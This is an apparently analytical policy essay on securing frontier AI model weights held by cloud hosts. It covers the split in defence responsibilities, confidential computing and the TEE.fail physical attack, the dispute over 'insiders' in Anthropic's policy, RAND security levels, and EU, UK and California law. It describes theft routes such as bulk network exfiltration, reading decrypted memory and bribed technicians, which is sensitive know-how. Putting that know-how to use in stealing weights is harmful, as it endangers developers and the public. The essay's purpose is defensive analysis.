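A thief who wants a model's weights can attack the developer or any host whose machines hold a copy. Developers have more to lose from a single copied file than banks do, because a frontier developer's weights are a large part of what it has to sell. A bank whose files leak still has its branches, licences and depositors.

### Who controls each defence

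The table assumes that a developer rents machines from a hyperscaler and installs its own software on them.

| Defence | What it has to stop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Intruders who remove a drive or attach a device to a machine | Host |
| Staff with physical or administrator access | Employees who misuse that access | Each company, for its own staff |
| Chips and firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware) | Hidden flaws and tampered updates | Chipmaker, and the host that installs the updates |
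| Layer separating tenants | Another customer reading the developer's data | Host |
| Encryption keys | Anyone who obtains the stored files | Developer decides who may use a key; host usually runs the service that keeps it |
| Network limits | Bulk copying of the weights to outside machines | Developer sets the rules; host's network enforces them |
| Developer's accounts | Thieves with a stolen password | Developer, though the host runs the login service |
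| Developer's code | Flaws and malicious changes | Developer |

A thief can steal a model's weights by getting past either the developer's security or the cloud host's. Even if the developer has careful staff and excellent code, a technician who opens a server can take the weights. Guarding the building well doesn't stop someone who logs in with a password stolen from the developer.

A developer can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its model's weights, but protecting the weights also depends on the cloud host's physical security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a limit among the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. At ten megabits per second, copying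 them would take more than nine days, which gives the developer time to notice. But someone inside the data centre could avoid the network altogether by taking the drive that stores the weights.

### Why encryption does not shut the host out

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, because a thief who steals a drive cannot read the files without the key. A developer that doesn't trust its host can keep the key with a different company. But a machine has to decrypt the weights into its memory to run the model, and anyone who can read that memory can then copy the weights.

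AWS says it built Nitro, the system that separates tenants on its machines, so that no employee can log in to the underlying server or read a customer's memory. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The review is reassuring about remote access, but the developer still relies on AWS to run Nitro as described and not to weaken it later.

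Confidential computing reduces that reliance. The processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory and signs a record of the software it is running. The developer releases the key only if the record matches what it expects, so the host should never see the weights in readable form. The developer then has to trust the chipmaker, and physical access to the machine remains a risk. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between the processor and the memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could also undermine the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not design these features to resist physical attacks, so the host's guards and cameras matter even if the developer encrypts everything it can.

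### Renting, owning and using a specialist

Anthropic rents computing capacity from AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and has deliberately spread its work among them, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Having several hosts protects it against running short of capacity, but its model weights are only as safe as the least secure site that holds them.

The host gains more control when it sells the developer's model to its own customers, as AWS does through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's documentation, the Bedrock team copies each developer's model and software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock can therefore keep its questions private from Anthropic. But Anthropic also cannot see the logs of those accounts, so it has to rely on AWS to notice a theft of the model.

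Google is both developer and host. It trains and runs its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, on chips it designed. It controls nearly all the defences and suffers the commercial loss if they fail, so it has good reason to pay for any protection that costs less than the expected loss it prevents. But it has no commercial reason to consider the harm that thieves could do to others.

The split returns when Google hosts Anthropic's models, because Google would lose less from the theft of Claude than from the theft of Gemini. Anthropic may still benefit from Google's interest in protecting Gemini, since the same guards protect both models when they run in the same building.

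Specialist data-centre operators vary in how much they control. A company such as Equinix mostly rents out space, power and cooling. The developer brings its own machines and runs everything on them, so the operator handles physical security. CoreWeave rents out the machines too, and has put some of them in buildings it leases from Core Scientific. The security of weights stored there would depend on the developer, CoreWeave and Core Scientific, but the developer would have a contract only with CoreWeave.

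Developers also combine these arrangements. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A lease may give Anthropic more control over the hardware than renting computing time would, but the company still needs somewhere to put the chips.

Many hosts compete with the developers they serve. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, and so does SpaceX, which merged with the developer xAI in 2026. A cloud provider would have little use for a bank's payments program, but it might learn a great deal from a competitor's weights. A developer therefore has to consider whether its host might steal from it as well as be careless.

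### Who would pay for a theft

Published cloud contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. In 2025, AWS's standard customer agreement capped the company's liability at what the customer had paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. It also excluded lost profits and the value of the customer's content, which would presumably include model weights.

Google Cloud's standard terms had a similar liability cap and also excluded lost profits, but neither limit applied if Google infringed the customer's intellectual property rights. Google could therefore owe a developer far more for copying the developer's model weights than for failing to stop someone else from stealing them.

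For a very large customer, the exclusions matter more than the cap. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Suppose thieves exploit a flaw in AWS's systems, costing Anthropic $20 billion in lost profits and $50 million for the investigation and repairs. If the standard terms applied, the cap would be around $11 billion, but the terms would exclude the lost profits, so Anthropic could recover at most $50 million, or about 0.25% of its loss.

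Anthropic may well have negotiated something better. Its $110 billion commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the future business AWS had under contract at the end of September 2026. But outsiders cannot check what Anthropic obtained. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, came with 33 exhibits. The exhibits Rijo lists include a chip lease and financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud hosting contract, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish.

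A developer's bargaining power is greatest before it signs. Anthropic has now committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. All its computing and infrastructure commitments come to $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only over a breach or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A theft from Amazon's or Microsoft's machines would release Anthropic from that company's contract only if it amounted to such a breach, which could take years to settle in court.

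Anthropic is committed to paying its hosts, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a theft let a competitor offer the same abilities for less, Anthropic could lose sales while its bills to the hosts stayed the same.

The filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is about AI disasters in general, but the misuse of a stolen model could cause one.

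A host that owns part of a developer bears some of the developer's losses. According to the newsletter post *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, and Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing. These stakes give a host a reason to protect the developer's model weights, and a bank's cloud provider usually has no comparable reason to protect the bank.

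A cloud host that owns part of an AI developer may still have too little financial reason to protect it. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%. Suppose a host with a 12% stake could lower the chance of a theft by five percentage points by spending $2 billion on better security, and that a theft would cut the developer's value by $100 billion. The spending would reduce the developer's expected loss by $5 billion, but the host's share of that would be only $600 million.

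| Who considers paying | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's shareholders together | $2 billion | $5 billion | +$3 billion |
| The host, counting only its 12% stake | $2 billion | $0.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |

The developer could offer to pay for the work, which is much easier to arrange with one large customer than with 50 banks. Alternatively, the host might do the work to protect its reputation.

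### Whether a host's employees count as insiders

Anthropic set security goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on how it manages the risks of its models. For models that needed ASL-3 protection, the company aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including "corporate espionage teams". The goal excluded attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic and by about ten other groups with comparable skills.

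On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It did not specify whether they had to work for Anthropic.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that the company was probably breaking its own policy. The argument by Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four steps:

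1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for any at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies offer Claude in many regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive approved the theft, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

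The fourth step is consistent with what researchers have shown about physical attacks. The second and third steps are inferences, because Habryka had no inside knowledge of how the hosts guard these machines. He cited an Anthropic report on confidential computing and noted that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres. However, Anthropic could have arranged special precautions without announcing them.

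Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May revision addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky said that the threat Habryka described was "out of scope". He also doubted that a hyperscaler would have a team for stealing from its partners, or that its executives would approve such a theft while AI capabilities are anywhere near current levels.

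Much of the exchange was about the word "insider". Karnofsky cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency that defines insiders by their authorised access, a definition that can include vendors. Habryka thought nearly everyone would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas other readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

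Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy referred to people with access to the *systems* that process the weights, many of whom have no permission to see the weights themselves. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why the policy used the wider wording. He said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise it.

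Habryka put the chance at about 6% that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider attempting such a theft worth the risk within the next year. Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, thought this absurd, because the theft would be a crime and the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. Hodak's objection is persuasive for a theft approved by a company's leaders, but it applies less to one by a technician bribed by a foreign government.

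If the policy counts a host's staff as insiders, Anthropic did not promise protection against those with the best access. If it counts them as outsiders, Anthropic promised a level of protection that depended heavily on precautions only the host could take. Clinton's statement does not settle which reading is correct, because a company can apply the same standard at every site and still leave the host's staff out of the threats it covers.

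The third version of the policy, which Anthropic released in February 2026, dropped the binding promise to pause development if safety measures fell behind and relied more on non-binding roadmaps. Even a precise definition of "insider" would give outsiders limited assurance if Anthropic can revise the policy that contains it.

### RAND's five security levels

An independent standard would make such promises easier to compare. The best-known attempt is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

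| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
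| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels apply to everything that protects the weights. A developer that meets SL4 in its own offices has not reached SL4 if it stores the weights with a host that could stop no attacker more capable than a criminal gang. RAND recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is difficult for a developer that sells its model through several clouds in dozens of regions. RAND's report does not settle the argument about insiders. As a participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed, it gives company employees as an example of an insider threat, so the category could include others, but it mentions hardly anyone else.

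RAND thought that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would take years of work with national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since begun to work out what that level would require of buildings, hardware, networks and staff. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the scale and recommends a higher level as a model's dangerous abilities increase. These efforts extend the 2024 levels, but they remain voluntary, and none gives a developer the right to inspect its host.

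### Laws that reach the host through the developer

Current AI laws in the EU and California place their security duties on developers.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Nothing, if it only rents out the machines |
| Security commitment in the EU code of practice | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it, if it has signed | Nothing, if it only rents out the machines |
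| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights | Nothing, if it only rents out the machines |

A hyperscaler that trains a powerful enough model has the same duties for that model as any other developer, but those duties do not cover a rival's weights that it stores in the same building.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Its reference to physical infrastructure makes the developer responsible for buildings that may belong to someone else. The Act does not give the developer a right to enter them, so Anthropic has to obtain any such right from AWS by contract.

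The European Commission enforces these duties and, since August 2026, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is about six times the most that DORA's penalties can reach over six months. The Commission's powers over these models are aimed at the developer. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not let it inspect a host's data centre.

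The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. An earlier draft asked them to reach RAND's SL3. The final version lets each developer define its own security goal, provided that the goal covers insiders as well as outside attackers. It also asks developers to:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
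- limit physical access to those places and inspect them for signs of tampering;
- use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs;
- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access.

A developer that owns its data centres can do all of this itself, but one that rents has to ask its host to do much of the work and prove that it has been done. The code allows alternative measures that achieve the same objective, which helps when a host refuses to let customers inspect its buildings. It is unclear whether a host's technicians count as contractors, so the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky could arise again under the code.

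SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", but the law sets no minimum level of security. This requirement probably covers models that customers can use only over the internet, since their weights remain unreleased. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Rijo puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

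The EU and California also treat a theft of model weights differently when it hasn't hurt anyone. Signatories of the EU code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. California requires developers to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

NIS 2 requires hosts in the EU to manage the risks to their systems and to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Those duties could cover a break-in at a data centre that holds model weights, but they do not set a standard for protecting a frontier model. SB 53 has no equivalent duty for hosts. If a technician in Virginia noticed that someone had opened a server holding a developer's weights, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would require the host to tell the developer, so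 the developer would have to rely on its contract with the host.

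## Whether direct oversight of hosts would correct the split incentives

The EU and California hold AI developers responsible for protecting their models' weights, but hosts control several of the defences. An overseer with power over the hosts could require them to maintain those defences. Researchers and politicians have proposed parts of such a regime, though most of their proposals would still place the main duties on developers.

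### Proposals for overseeing hosts

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that hosts should help governments oversee AI by protecting models from theft, keeping records of customers that use very large amounts of computing power, checking what those customers report, and cutting off any that break the rules. Governments could make security measures mandatory for hosts, as the United States already does for data centres that hold health records or defence data. They could also license hosts and carry out spot checks. Heim and colleagues wanted extra scrutiny where a host and a developer have close financial ties, because both profit from rapid progress and might collude on false reports. They did not set a security standard, and offered their ideas as a starting point for debate.

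The US government began with a Commerce Department proposal in September 2024 that AI developers and cloud providers report on frontier models and large computing clusters, including their cybersecurity measures (Insurance Journal, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

Later proposals mostly concern developers. The strictest option in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), would make developers of high-risk models submit security plans, admit inspectors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and face simulated attacks by government hackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect their model weights and notify it of large data centres.

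In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced two bills that treat models and data centres separately. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that one would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. The other would require large data centres to disclose their energy and water use, but not their security. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls for government oversight of cloud operations that affect national security. It focuses on how Chinese customers might use American machines rather than on what thieves might take from those machines.

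Some leading AI companies would prefer to oversee themselves. King & Spalding report that these companies have proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. Mitch and colleagues take seriously the objection that strict security rules could shut out smaller companies and slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar rules.

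Of these proposals, only the one by Heim and colleagues would regulate how hosts protect other companies' models. The case for a full regime rests on seven premises:

1. Hosts control defences that developers cannot inspect.
2. Much of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders.
3. Contracts between developers and hosts do not solve the problem.
4. An overseer could judge whether a host's defences would stop attackers who work for a state.
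5. The overseer's sanctions would change what hosts do.
6. The overseer would have legal power over the hosts that matter.
7. Better security at the host would not simply leave the gap on the developer's side.

### Premise 1: what developers cannot inspect

A developer may not need to inspect a data center if the machines inside prevent the host's staff from accessing what runs on them, as AWS says its Nitro system does. Amazon also has its own reason to make Nitro work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a statement in which Amazon lists Nitro among the protections for its own frontier models.

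But physical attacks are still possible, and Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could see its hosts' camera footage or tamper-proof records of who had approached the machines. Even if it could, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered every machine, or that the machines were where the host said they were. An inspector who could arrive unannounced and compare the servers with the host's records could check both.

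The premise is therefore fairly strong for physical security and weaker for remote access. Better hardware could weaken it further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, discusses hardware that would protect weights in places where today's confidential computing is not secure enough. Someone would still have to check that hardware, but a developer would depend less on the host's guards.

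### Premise 2: harm to outsiders

*AI Security Priorities* points out that thieves could strip a stolen model of its safeguards and distribute it widely. The victims might have no connection to the developer or its host. Mitch and colleagues compare this with the American chemical industry, where more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a plant. An owner who counted only the plant's losses would spend too little on protecting the people nearby.

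Nobody knows how large the harm from a stolen model would be. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent for an AI company's security failure causing serious harm to society. The harm depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of models that anyone can download. If the lead is small, the developer may bear most of the loss.

One participant in the LessWrong debate about Anthropic suggested that weak security might benefit outsiders. A company might hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that its competitors could steal, so the race to build more powerful models might slow down. Other countries could also examine a stolen model to see whether it threatened them. The participant called this a terrible substitute for proper audits, but was not confident that anything better would come along.

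That argument works only if the thieves are mostly worried competitors. A criminal group would use the model for other purposes, and a competitor that stole the best model might race harder. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that theft would make the race worse. The premise is plausible, but an overseer relying on it would have to decide how much protection to require without a good estimate of the harm.

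### Premise 3: contracts between large companies

Large developers can bargain much harder than banks. Sean puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google alone at $121.3 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts another $131 billion that the company has on hand. A customer of that size can ask for separate guarded rooms and independent audits, and offer to pay for them.

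To see what such a deal could achieve, suppose a host could make the theft of a developer's weights less likely by spending $2 billion.

| Who benefits from the protection | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Host | $0.8 billion |
| Developer | $5 billion |
| Outsiders | $10 billion |
| Everyone together | $15.8 billion |

The host would not spend the money on its own, because it would lose $1.2 billion. But if the developer paid it $1.5 billion, the host would gain a net $0.3 billion and the developer a net $3.5 billion, so they would not need a regulator.

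Paying a host for better security works only if the developer can check that the host has provided it, and some of the defences are hard to check from outside. Size does not guarantee good security either, since Microsoft failed to retire an old signing key even though the US government was among the customers that depended on it. Anthropic also relies on its hosts to sell its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic would put those sales at risk if it threatened to leave a host. Smaller developers have less bargaining power.

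Even a perfect contract between the host and the developer would not account for losses to anyone else. If the protection cost $8 billion instead of $2 billion, it would save the two of them only $5.8 billion together. They would not buy it, even though it would prevent $15.8 billion in losses overall.

A developer's contract with its host can secure protections that are cheap and easy to verify. An overseer would add most where the developer cannot check the host's work, or where a protection is worth its cost only when losses to outsiders are counted.

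Two other remedies, liability and equity stakes, would change what the host stands to lose. Liability could make the host pay for harm to outsiders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that EU law already subjects software and AI systems to no-fault product liability, but victims would struggle to prove which stolen model had harmed them and whose lapse had allowed the theft. An equity stake makes the host share the developer's losses but not those of outsiders, and the stake can be small. Google, for example, is projected to own only 13.7% of Anthropic after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

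### Premise 4: judging defences against states

Financial supervisors know how to examine governance, recovery plans and technology risk, but they do not normally know which data-centre technicians a foreign intelligence service has approached or which chip flaws it has learned to exploit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that companies would need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies to withstand a state attacker, especially at the top two of RAND's five security levels.

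A regime for AI hosts could have a different overseer. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency could test developers' defences, since their specialists already do this free of charge for defence contractors. The same teams could test a host. The United States also already vets cloud companies through FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies and sets stricter requirements for more sensitive data.

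Experience with such programmes is mixed. FedRAMP has been so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. The office that enforces security rules for American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while reported breaches rose sharply. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools used to certify companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Mitch and colleagues collected these cases from regimes that were generally easier to run than one designed to stop foreign spies.

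Overseeing AI hosts has the advantage of involving far fewer companies, but the best-informed agencies have a conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through overseeing hosts, and a foreign developer might not want the NSA inside its data centre. An overseer should therefore be able to examine the defences without receiving the weights. Warner's bill, which is intended for testing models, would instead require developers to give the NSA the weights, creating another copy to protect.

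The premise could be true of a cyber agency with enough specialists and access to intelligence, but probably not of the European Supervisory Authorities or the UK's financial regulators acting alone.

### Premise 5: when a sanction changes a host's decision

A host that considered only money would invest in a protection if:

**Cost < the host's own avoided loss + (chance of detection × sanction)**

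"Detection" here means that the overseer discovers the missing protection, whether or not a theft has taken place.

The protection in the earlier example costs $2 billion and saves the host $0.8 billion. Suppose the host has a yearly turnover of $200 billion. Under a weak regime, the overseer has a 10% chance of noticing that the protection is missing and can impose a sanction of 0.5% of turnover, roughly DORA's maximum penalty. Under a strong regime, the chance rises to 60% and the sanction to 2% of turnover, the cap that Mitch and colleagues suggest for fines on developers.

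| | No regime | Weak regime | Strong regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own avoided loss | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Chance of detection | None | 10% | 60% |
| Sanction if detected | None | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected sanction | None | $0.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Most the host would spend | $0.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Does it spend $2 billion? | No | No | Yes |

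More inspectors would not fix the weak regime, because the host would spend at most $1.8 billion even if they were certain to find the gap. But with a $4 billion sanction, a 30% chance of detection would be enough for the host to break even.

The inspectors' skill matters as well as their number. Suppose they sometimes penalise a host that has made the investment, because they cannot always tell good security from bad. The host then cares only about how much investing lowers its chance of a sanction. If that chance is 60% without the protection and 40% with it, investing saves the host an expected 20% of $4 billion, or $0.8 billion. The most it would spend falls to $1.6 billion, so it does not invest.

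The strong regime alone would also fail to secure the $8 billion protection, because the host would spend no more than $3.2 billion. But if the developer contributed $4.9 billion, slightly less than it stands to save, the host would have to pay only $3.1 billion and would go ahead. Sanctions and contracts can therefore work together, although a developer might refuse to contribute, hoping that the overseer would force the host to pay for everything.

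Fines have to be large to have this effect. In RAND's illustrative scheme, fines for the most serious violations start at $10 million, plus $5 million for each day the problem continues. Such a fine would take more than two years to reach $4 billion. Warner's bill would set a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year, for refusing the NSA access to a model.

The main objection to this premise is that an overseer would hesitate to close down a large host, because developers could not quickly replace it. But the overseer could restrict a single site, for example by forbidding the host to accept new frontier models at a data centre that had failed an inspection, while existing services continued. Anthropic already uses several hosts and might be able to train its next model elsewhere. The restriction could still hurt Anthropic more than the host, because Anthropic has promised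 to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Contracts would need to release developers from paying for restricted sites.

There is little direct evidence that regulation of this kind improves security. Mitch and colleagues studied American regimes in sectors including nuclear power, electricity, chemicals and health care, but had too little public data to say which produced the best results.

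### Premise 6: power over hosts in the United States

Much of the hosting is in the United States, where EU inspectors need a provider's consent to enter a data centre. A European regime could protect the copies of a model kept in Europe, but thieves could still steal the model by taking a copy kept elsewhere.

Suppose a developer keeps its weights at 20 sites, five of them in the EU, and each site has an independent 1% chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%. If European oversight halved the risk at the five EU sites, the overall chance would fall only to about 16%. The benefit would be smaller if thieves shifted to the other 15 sites.

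An American regime would reach much further. *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, discusses an earlier US proposal and argues that American rules on cloud providers affect customers around the world because American companies dominate the market. But the United States has no such regime for protecting weights. An executive order from June 2026 only invites developers to submit models for testing before release. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the Congress ends.

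The European Commission could instead use its power over developers under the EU AI Act. It could treat a developer as failing its duty to secure a model's physical infrastructure if it keeps the weights with a host that no competent body has examined, wherever the host is. The developer would then have to ask its American hosts to accept inspections or explain how else it could prove that those hosts are secure. This approach would be useless against a developer willing to stop selling in Europe.

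Heim and colleagues worry that hosts and their customers would move to countries with laxer rules. They suggest coordinating internationally, as countries do against money laundering, and possibly reserving access to advanced chips for countries that enforce the standards. Until the United States takes part in such coordination, the premise holds for only a minority of the relevant sites.

### Premise 7: the gap on the developer's side

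Suppose that each year thieves have a 4% chance of getting through the host's defences and, independently, a 4% chance of getting through the developer's.

| | Chance through the host | Chance through the developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before oversight | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |
| Host improves | 1% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Host improves, developer's risk rises | 1% | 7% | 7.9% |

Overseeing the host would achieve nothing if the developer's risk rose by as much as the host's fell. This could happen if thieves who could no longer bribe the host's technicians tried harder to steal a developer's password. A developer might also take less care knowing that an official was checking the host, just as a bank might with its cloud provider.

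If its host became more secure, a well-informed developer would have a small reason to strengthen its own defences, because closing a gap in them is worth more when thieves cannot go through the host instead. But this does not stop attackers from changing their methods. Heim and colleagues say that strong security at the host is not enough without strong security at the developer.

This premise therefore fails for a regime that examines only hosts. An overseer would need to examine hosts and developers together, and it could build on the duties that the EU and California already place on developers.

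### Cyber laws that already cover cloud companies

General cybersecurity law deals with part of the problem because it applies directly to cloud companies and protects customers in every industry. The main EU law is NIS 2. The UK's equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' latest changes on 7 December.

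| | NIS 2 | UK Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts covered | Cloud and data-centre companies, mostly medium-sized or larger | Cloud companies, data centres above a size threshold, and suppliers designated as critical |
| First warning of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Notice to customers | Where appropriate, if the incident is likely to disrupt their service | If the incident has probably harmed them |
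| Maximum fine for the most important companies or most serious breaches | At least €10 million or 2% of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, in the version introduced in 2025 |

The Bill's rule on notifying customers could be particularly useful to AI developers. According to Business Quarter, hosts would have to report significant incidents that affect the security of their systems, even if services continue. They would then have to identify the customers who were probably harmed and keep them informed. If a host discovered that thieves had copied a model's weights from a British data centre, it would have to tell the developer.

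The UK's duties depend on further legislation and codes of practice, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, and Baker McKenzie expects the law to take full effect by 2028 (*UK Cyber Security Bill*, 2026). In 2025 the government planned to cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs them only for itself, according to Capacity Media's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains*. Those thresholds are low enough to include any site that trains frontier models, even one the developer owns.

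Ministers kept adding to the Bill as it went through Parliament. In August 2026 the government was considering a power to ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026). In October it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Neither measure sets a standard for protecting model weights.

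Singapore has gone further by licensing data centres. Its parliament passed a law in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to hold a licence (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. A government can therefore regulate hosts directly without first designating them as critical to finance.

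These laws already provide some of what a new regime would add. A fine of 2% of a group's turnover is as large as the sanction in the strong regime above. NIS 2 also lets authorities inspect the most important companies and, unlike under DORA, give them binding instructions. It bases its largest fines on the whole group's turnover, which avoids the doubt about subsidiaries under DORA.

Detection is the weaker part because NIS 2's inspectors have no specific standard for frontier weights and must cover many other industries. If they had a 10% chance of noticing a missing protection, a $4 billion fine would raise the most the host would spend by only $0.4 billion, to $1.2 billion, and the $2 billion protection would still not be worth buying to the host. The EU and UK might therefore gain more from adding a standard and a specialist inspection team to their cyber laws than from creating a separate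 regime.

### What a regime for hosts would have to specify

The overseer would first need a rule for deciding which companies to cover. DORA's numerical tests would be unsuitable because they count customers, and could miss a data centre that serves only one frontier developer but holds model weights worth stealing. A better rule would cover every company that controls a place where a frontier model's weights are stored or run, including the landlord of a leased building and a developer that owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues also argue that a company should not escape oversight by describing its use of computing power as internal.

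The rule would then have to define which models it covers. Mitch and colleagues suggest using the number of calculations in training, with the strictest duties above 10<sup>26</sup>. This is easy to apply but could miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous. Warner's bill instead uses a model's performance on tasks that pose serious risks, which is a more direct measure of danger but easier to dispute. A regime could use the number of calculations to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide how much protection they need. It should also cover unreleased models, even though no customer depends on them yet.

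The security standard is the hardest part. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed attempt to define RAND's highest security level, would keep model weights in isolated sections of the network called weight enclaves. Each enclave would sit in a single building, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Anyone moving out more data than the enclave's limit allows would have to carry it on encrypted physical media, so a thief could do much less with a stolen password.

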